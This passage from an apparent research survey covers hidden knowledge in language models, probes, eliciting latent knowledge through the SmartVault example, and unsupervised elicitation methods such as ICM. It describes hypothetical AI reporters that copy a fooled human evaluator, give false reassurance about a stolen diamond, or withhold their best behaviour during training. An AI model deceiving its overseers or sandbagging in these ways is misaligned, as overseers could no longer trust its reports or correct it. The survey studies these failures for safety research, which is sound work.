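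A large gap in K does not guarantee a large gain in accuracy. Gemma had the largest gap but gained least from the probe, even with the true answers added. K counts every pair in the right order, whereas accuracy depends only on which answer comes first.

### What the probe adds

The probe learned from labelled examples, so some of its success could come from the labels. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping facts from its training questions, so it could not have memorised the answers, but it could still have learned what right answers usually look like. Its wrong examples were sampled at a temperature of 2, which produces many odd responses, while the added true answers are tidy names from a database. A probe that only gave higher scores to tidy names would rank many of these true answers highly. This could be tested by adding the true answer from a different question of the same type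 as a candidate and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, used a similar control in another task. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a route on a grid and a possible end point, and asked whether the route ended there. Every wrong end point was the right one for another route, so the form of an end point didn't reveal whether it was correct. On short routes, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO". On longer routes, both were close to chance. A probe can therefore detect information that the output scores don't reflect, but only where the model has computed part of the answer.

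In the main experiment, the same model was tested on 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and output "YES" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the output scores for "YES" and "NO" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. The model output "YES" even when that difference was relatively small. Requiring a larger difference for a "YES" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent without using the activations. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.01, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99.

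Villuri and colleagues conclude that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* similarly reports that correct answers are often among a model's high-probability tokens but aren't its final choice. But a badly placed threshold can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*. Moving a threshold doesn't reorder the answers, so it doesn't change K, and the best external score in that paper was already the probability of a verdict.

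Their results on generated answers give more reason to doubt probes. When models wrote the conclusions themselves, ten visible features, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. This test compared answers to different questions, but it shows how easily a probe can rely on such features.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information that another model's do not. Probes were trained to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes that read a different model's activations usually did about as well, because the two models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80 per cent of the factual questions. Where the models differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions and none on mathematics. This suggests that each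 model has some factual information of its own, but the experiment can't show that a model recognises a particular answer, because the probes' input didn't include one.

Even a signal specific to the model may not indicate whether an answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether what it recalls is true. If so, a false answer with strong associations, like BMW for the B58, could produce internal states much like those for a true one.

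### Why recognising is easier than recalling

To rank the true answer first, a model only has to rule out the other candidates. Picking one name from 250 takes about 8 bits of information, while picking one from a million takes about 20. Suppose a model knows only that someone's husband was a Norwegian painter. If only one candidate fits, a probe could rank him first even if the model never learned that the two were married. The 9 per cent may therefore include answers that the model could pick from a short list but not recall in full.

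*GhazalBench* (2026) reports that some models almost never complete lines of classic Persian verse correctly, but when given three possible continuations, they choose the right one much more often than chance.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compared recognition and recall for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent when asked in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. Reversing multiple-choice questions did not make them harder for any of the 13 models. The models had evidently stored a link that worked in both directions, but could not always use it to produce the answer.

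Models sometimes choose wrongly even when the right answer is in front of them, so recall is not the only obstacle. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes could read correct answers that models did not select. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, whose public training text let them find facts about things mentioned only once in it. Probes separated right from wrong answers to questions about these facts with a score of 84 per cent, but the models expressed the right answer only 54 per cent of the time. The gap narrowed in larger models. The two figures measure different tasks, however, so the gap between them doesn't measure the amount of hidden knowledge.

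A small hint can help a model produce an answer it otherwise only recognises. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the first character of either the right answer or a plausible wrong one, and they continued more confidently from the right character on about 60 to 67 per cent of questions. But without the hint, a program has to find the right character itself, and the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start. Trying 36 possible first characters with Llama-3.1-8B therefore helped only about as much as beam search, a standard method that keeps several likely partial answers.

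### Other prompts and reasoning before the answer

An answer missing from 1,000 samples may still appear with another prompt. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording of each question, asked for the answer alone, and did not optimise the instructions.

Calderon and colleagues tested whether context helps models recall facts by giving them the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appeared. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro could then supply 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without the passage or any reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. The researchers suggest that models can recall much of their apparently hidden knowledge in the right context.

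However, their definitions make the gap look larger. A model counts as storing a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all of four other tests. If a model passed each test independently 90 per cent of the time, it would seem to store 99 per cent of facts and know only 66 per cent. The real tests are not independent, but some of the reported gap probably comes from this difference in strictness.

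Reasoning helps models answer factual questions even when there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models. On two sets of mostly simple factual questions, reasoning raised pass@k for k up to 100, and in one case nearly doubled it. This suggests that reasoning changes which answers a model can produce, as well as how often it produces the ones it could already give.

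Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with repetitions of "Let me think.", its accuracy on one set still rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse. The content of the reasoning matters too. Models often listed related facts before answering, and giving them a short list of those facts with reasoning switched off recovered most of the gain in pass@k. But when a model invented some of the facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

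Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of those they had not stored. The difference supports the idea that reasoning retrieves existing facts, since lucky guesses should help with both kinds.

### Training on other questions

Reinforcement learning can improve recall without any written reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained models to answer factual questions directly, with a reward for being right, and removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, was as follows, in per cent:

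| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.3 | 27.0 |
| GRPO | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 |

The base model gave no correct answer to some test questions in 128 samples. After GRPO, the models answered 6 to 13 per cent of these questions correctly when they always chose the most likely token. Training on other facts had made the correct answers easier to retrieve. No method of selecting from the original samples could have produced them.

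The base models nearly caught up when they had 256 attempts, so most of the recovered knowledge was rare in their outputs rather than unreachable. This was also an easier test than the one in *Inside-Out*, because failing in 128 attempts is weaker evidence that an answer is out of reach than failing in 1,000. On SimpleQA, a harder set where the models began at 4 to 5 per cent, GRPO brought no meaningful gain.

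In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) chose test facts that probably appeared often in the training text but that Qwen3-8B had failed to give in three runs. They then trained the model on rare facts of other kinds. Accuracy on the test facts rose from 0 to 10.1 per cent with GRPO and to 9.6 per cent with repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It reached 2.4 per cent with a single round of rejection sampling and less than 1 per cent with fine-tuning on the reference answers. Three failures are weak evidence that the model could not produce a fact, but if the gains came only from luck on a new attempt, they should have been similar for all four methods.

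The results of the two studies conflict on whether training on failures helps. GRPO did far better than repeated rejection sampling in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but the two methods performed equally well here. In both studies, the model learned from fresh samples on some questions and then recalled facts it had not practised. Neither study first used a probe to find answers that the model could recognise but not produce. Finding those answers first and then training the model on other questions would show how many of the answers in Gekhman and colleagues' 9 per cent it can learn to produce.

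## When the evaluator cannot recognise the best answer: eliciting latent knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues had the correct answers to their questions, so they could tell that models held some facts without ever stating them. This check isn't possible for questions that people can't answer, which are the ones where a model's knowledge would be most useful. Someone still has to decide which of the model's answers are good, and that person may be wrong.

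Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation.

### The diamond and the camera

Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building whose sensors and machinery guard a diamond. An AI system runs the machinery. Its core is a predictor, a network that predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences, scores each predicted video with a model of human judgement, and carries out the sequence with the best score.

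Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a fake on the pedestal. Both predicted videos show a diamond, so both get a good score.

To predict the video correctly, however, the predictor has to work out what the actions do to the diamond and the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore say it "knows" about the tampering, meaning that its internal computation contains the information. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the system to report such information. The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough search might find actions that fool those cameras too.

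Developers could add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI could run the building, so that any tampering would be obvious. This training could produce either of two reporters:

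- The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks the diamond by its coordinates, this reporter checks whether they lie inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

Wherever people can tell what happened, the two reporters give the same answers and get full marks, so the training score can't distinguish them. When the tampering would fool a person, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

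Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case where it produces the human simulator. They don't claim to know which reporter the method would actually produce. This standard is deliberately strict, and failing it doesn't show that a method would usually fail.

### Selection with a mistaken judge

Suppose a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake, and a model writes reports on the vault. It honestly describes the theft in 30 per cent of its reports and gives false reassurance in the other 70 per cent. The evaluator sees only the video and prefers the reassuring reports. Best-of-4 sampling then returns an honest report only when all four samples are honest, which happens with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent.

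| Samples | At least one is honest (%) | The chosen report is honest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 51 | 9 |
| 4 | 76 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 94 | 0.007 |

Coverage is good here, but better sampling makes the result worse because it gives the evaluator more chances to find a report it prefers. Reward models that misjudge only rare answers can still help with few samples, but this evaluator makes the result worse from the second sample onwards.

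Training has the same problem. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would keep only the false reports. In a GRPO group with three honest reports and seven false ones, each honest report would have an advantage of −1.53 and each false one +0.65. A steering vector built from the evaluator's labels would point from honesty towards reassurance.

Average results can hide the damage. Suppose the evaluator recognises the honest report on 90 per cent of questions and prefers the false one on the rest, and the model is honest 30 per cent of the time on both kinds. With enough samples, overall honesty rises from 30 to about 90 per cent. A test limited to questions that people can check would show almost perfect honesty and miss the fall to almost zero on the others.

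Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. If an evaluator mislabels 20 per cent of answers at random, no reporter can predict the mistakes, and a truthful reporter matches 80 per cent of the labels, the best achievable rate. If the mistakes all occur where tampering has fooled the evaluator, a human simulator matches every label while the truthful reporter still matches 80 per cent, so training on those labels would favour the simulator.

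Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of these points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable, so an honest answer can still be false. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, any system that does as well as possible on the training objective in every situation must copy the evaluator instead of being honest. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, training may produce a system that copies the evaluator, provided the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside the training data.

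Their example is a model that learns to label programs as correct or faulty. An engineer's labels may all be right on ordinary programs, so "is this correct?" and "would the engineer call this correct?" have the same answers. The answers differ on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem about perfect feedback shows only that this failure is possible. It assumes that the training method does not favour any system over others that do equally well, but real training may favour some solutions, such as simpler ones. Friedl and colleagues suggest exploring feedback based on a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

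Another idea is to tell the model how reliable its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. In the test, it described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a setting outside the training range.

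False agreement fell to 21.6 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent after training without the descriptions, and accuracy was 73.8 per cent instead of 51.5. Results varied widely because only six of the nine runs learned to use the descriptions. Whenever s was below 1, the reward favoured the truth, so the model had trained with evaluators who rewarded the truth. The SmartVault's owner wouldn't know which judgements were wrong and would have trouble writing accurate descriptions.

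### Looking for better training data

Christiano and colleagues looked for training data on which a human simulator would give wrong answers. A trusted person could run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage using inside knowledge. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one. An observer who checks only three of the others would notice nothing wrong, so a reporter that copied this observer would give an answer that doesn't match the label.

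However, a reporter that copied a more thorough person, who checked all 100, would get the label right but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Giving people AI assistants would let them label harder cases, but a reporter could then learn to copy the assisted people, and would miss whatever they still couldn't understand.

Christiano and colleagues expect such a gap could remain, because training a network to predict may take fewer resources than producing explanations that people can follow. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold might take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. In the worst case, the predictor might not represent the world in terms of objects like diamonds, so nobody would know which part of its computation to translate.

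The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical camera footage. The diamond is safe in one, while in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answer to both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. This would rule out a pure human simulator, but might not rule out a reporter that reacted to some other difference, such as unusual activity in the building.

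### From cases people can check to cases they can't

Training on checkable cases could still work in practice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives three conditions for this. Success on the checkable task must reliably indicate success on the real one, this relationship must still hold when the model moves from training to use, and the model must keep performing well after that move. With a human simulator, success on the checkable task stops indicating success on the real one when tampering becomes too subtle for people to detect.

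Early evidence on easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a model trains on easy problems and is tested on hard ones, was encouraging. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), training on easy data recovered 70 to 100 per cent of the gap between an unsupervised baseline and training on hard data. If the baseline scored 50 per cent and training on hard data gave 80, training on easy data would give 71 to 80. The benefit seemed to shrink when the difference in difficulty was large.

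Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker generalisation. They used results from thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty β of each question and the ability θ of each model, assuming that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

A model has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73 per cent chance when its ability is one unit higher. Kordi and colleagues split each of six tests into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group and tested them on the others. Training mostly helped on groups of similar difficulty. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models trained on the easiest group improved on nearby groups but did poorly on groups from about the middle of the difficulty range upwards. Across the tests, accuracy sometimes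 fell below that of the untrained model when the training and test groups differed greatly in difficulty.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure difficulty. Earlier studies often used human measures such as school grade, which hardly matched what was difficult for models. A set of questions that people call hard can therefore contain many that are easy for models.

Neither study directly tests whether a reporter stays honest. Kordi and colleagues' models may have failed on hard questions because they lacked the ability to answer them. In the SmartVault, the predictor already has the information, and a case is hard because people can't check it. A reporter that learned to translate the predictor's knowledge might handle such cases easily, even if they would be impossible for one that learned to copy people's answers.

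Cases the evaluator cannot check may also differ in form from those it can. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on small planning problems helped with larger ones in the same form, except when the training was plain fine-tuning. When the same procedure was expressed in another form, training had almost no effect or even hurt performance.

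A related approach, weak-to-strong generalisation, trains a capable model on unreliable labels for the hard task itself. As Awano and Suzuki (2026) recount in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-4 trained on labels from the much weaker GPT-2 could outperform it. The suggested explanation is that training draws out concepts the stronger model learned in pretraining.

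Awano and Suzuki prove that this can happen in simple two-layer networks. They assume that pretraining has narrowed the search for the right feature to s dimensions out of a much larger number. The strong network then needs roughly s^1.5 examples to find it, regardless of the total number of dimensions. But the theorem guarantees accuracy only up to a limit that depends partly on the weak network's errors, so it doesn't show that the strong network can overcome all of them.

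### Labels that a model gives itself

Another approach leaves out human labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tuned models on labels that the models assigned themselves. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a set of claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and looks for a way of labelling them true or false that fits together. It gives a set of labels D the score

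U(D) = α × Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each claim xᵢ, the program shows the model all the other claims with their labels and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the assigned label yᵢ. For 100 claims, the sum is −10.5 if each probability is 0.9 and −51.1 if each is 0.6. The second term, I(D), counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem as true. The constant α, usually 50, sets the balance between the terms.

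Without the penalty for contradictions, a model could get a high score by giving every claim the same label. In tests on Alpaca, where the task is to decide which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, this almost always happened when Wen and colleagues removed the penalty.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give a few examples, usually eight, random labels, and fix any contradictions.
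2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this causes a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the new set if its score is higher. If the score is lower by an amount d, accept it with probability exp(−d/T).
5. Repeat, gradually lowering T.

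Accepting some worse sets early on helps the search escape from a bad start. With Wen and colleagues' settings, the program accepts a drop of 5 about 61 per cent of the time at first and about 2 per cent after 1,000 steps.

They tested ICM on base models from the Llama 3.1 family. The table shows accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning on each kind of label, except in the gender task, where the labelled examples went into the prompt:

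| Task | No examples or training | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Reference or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions: right or wrong | 48 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA answers: true or false | 60 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca: the better of two replies | 50 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | about 65 | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 |

In the last column, the Alpaca figure comes from ordinary human annotators, and the others come from the datasets' correct labels. The gender task is the closest to the SmartVault, because human annotators were right only about 60 per cent of the time. ICM did not use their judgements, and it brought out an ability greater than theirs.

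ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task.

They also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one whose reward model was trained on high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Claude reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison depends on the accuracy of its scores.

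ICM can't find a preference when nothing would lead the model to apply it. When Wen and colleagues set a preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than chance. Wen, Ankner and colleagues add in their summary of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, that people still have to specify the task because ICM gives them limited control over the resulting model.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence as the log-probability of a whole set of answers, adding one answer at a time and conditioning each on those before it. ICM's score is slightly different because it conditions every label on all the others. The paper explains that the useful information comes from the pretrained model, so choosing coherent answers improves accuracy to the extent that the model is a good guide to the correct ones.

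That condition matters for the SmartVault, where a human simulator's answers can also be coherent because people's mistaken beliefs often fit together. If the pretrained model can predict "what people would believe" more easily than "what is true", ICM will favour the human simulator's answers.

### How much simpler techniques achieve

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of ICM were necessary in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. They tried putting examples with random labels in the prompt. They also tried bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next, together with a rule that removed contradictions. The table shows how much of the gap between the untrained model and correct labels each technique closed, in per cent, as a range across datasets:

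| Technique | With examples in the prompt | With repeated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93 | 62–96 |
| Bootstrapping without contradictions | 83–100 | 91–99 |

Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, but they can show the model what kind of task it faces and how to answer. Gains from random labels are therefore good evidence of ability the model already had. These gains also show that matching correct labels on these datasets is an easier test of ICM than it first appears.

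Wen and colleagues' training sets had about 2,000 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points. The simple techniques mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50 to 55 per cent. Shrivastava and colleagues think larger training runs probably teach the model something new as well as eliciting what it already knows. They did not test ICM with this many examples.

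They had trouble reproducing ICM even on small sets. With the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Without correct labels, a user wouldn't know when to stop.

The TruthfulQA result also depended partly on the correct labels, because the rule against contradictions used them to decide which answers to a question had to share a label. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg had the same label as answers to a question about Europe's biggest non-capital city, so a model that was sure about Rome would get all four right. Wen and colleagues found only moderately worse results on TruthfulQA without the rule, so this leak probably explains only part of the gain.

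### Three harder tests

The benchmarks in these studies were unusually favourable. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made them harder in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested bootstrapped prompts, which need much less compute than ICM, and several probes. One method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without labels to give a claim and its denial confident, opposite scores. They trained another probe on labelled comparisons of numbers, hoping it would generalise to harder tasks.

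They first added features that might be more salient to a model than truth. They paired each GSM8K problem with one right and one wrong solution, and stated in the prompt that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion is the most worrying of these features for the SmartVault, because following it resembles reporting what a person believes.

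Canavan and colleagues used a prompt that asked whether each of a set of political statements was factually correct. Almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Changing the question in the prompt was not enough to make these methods label statements by accuracy.

They then unbalanced the training data. In real security work, nearly all the available examples may be harmless, so they trained the methods on computer commands of which 99 or 100 per cent were safe. Only the probe trained on comparing numbers, which didn't use the unbalanced data, reached an AUROC above 0.75 at telling malicious commands from safe ones. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance did not always reduce performance, though. On GSM8K, CCS worked about as well or better when every training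 solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was right.

The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the opinions. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

where G is the set of scores for mathematics and X is an equal mixture of the scores for mathematics and opinions. The measure is 50 per cent if the two groups have identical distributions, and approaches 100 per cent if the opinions all score close to the mathematics average. Some methods separated right from wrong mathematics with an AUROC above 0.8, but none that worked without labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60 per cent. They were about as confident about unanswerable questions as about arithmetic.

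Two remedies helped in only some of the tests. One combines 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some track truth. The other adds labels from an easy task to unsupervised training. On the political statements, certain combinations of probes were the only methods that followed factual accuracy more closely than political leaning. But the combinations did no better than the other unsupervised methods at separating sexually explicit comments from toxic ones, and none exceeded 0.75 on the unbalanced commands or 60 per cent relative confidence on the unanswerable questions.

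These results may even overstate how well the unsupervised probes work. Such a probe finds a direction but doesn't identify which end of it means "true", and Canavan and colleagues used the correct labels to choose the better end. But they did not test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model, which might do better.

They also left out systems that deliberately interfere with elicitation. In general, if a model withheld its best behaviour during training, there would be no examples of that behaviour to select.

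Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets with these difficulties, because failures in real use may go unnoticed. If a company used such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, it would have no correct labels to check the results against, and might not discover that the method didn't work until after serious harm had occurred.
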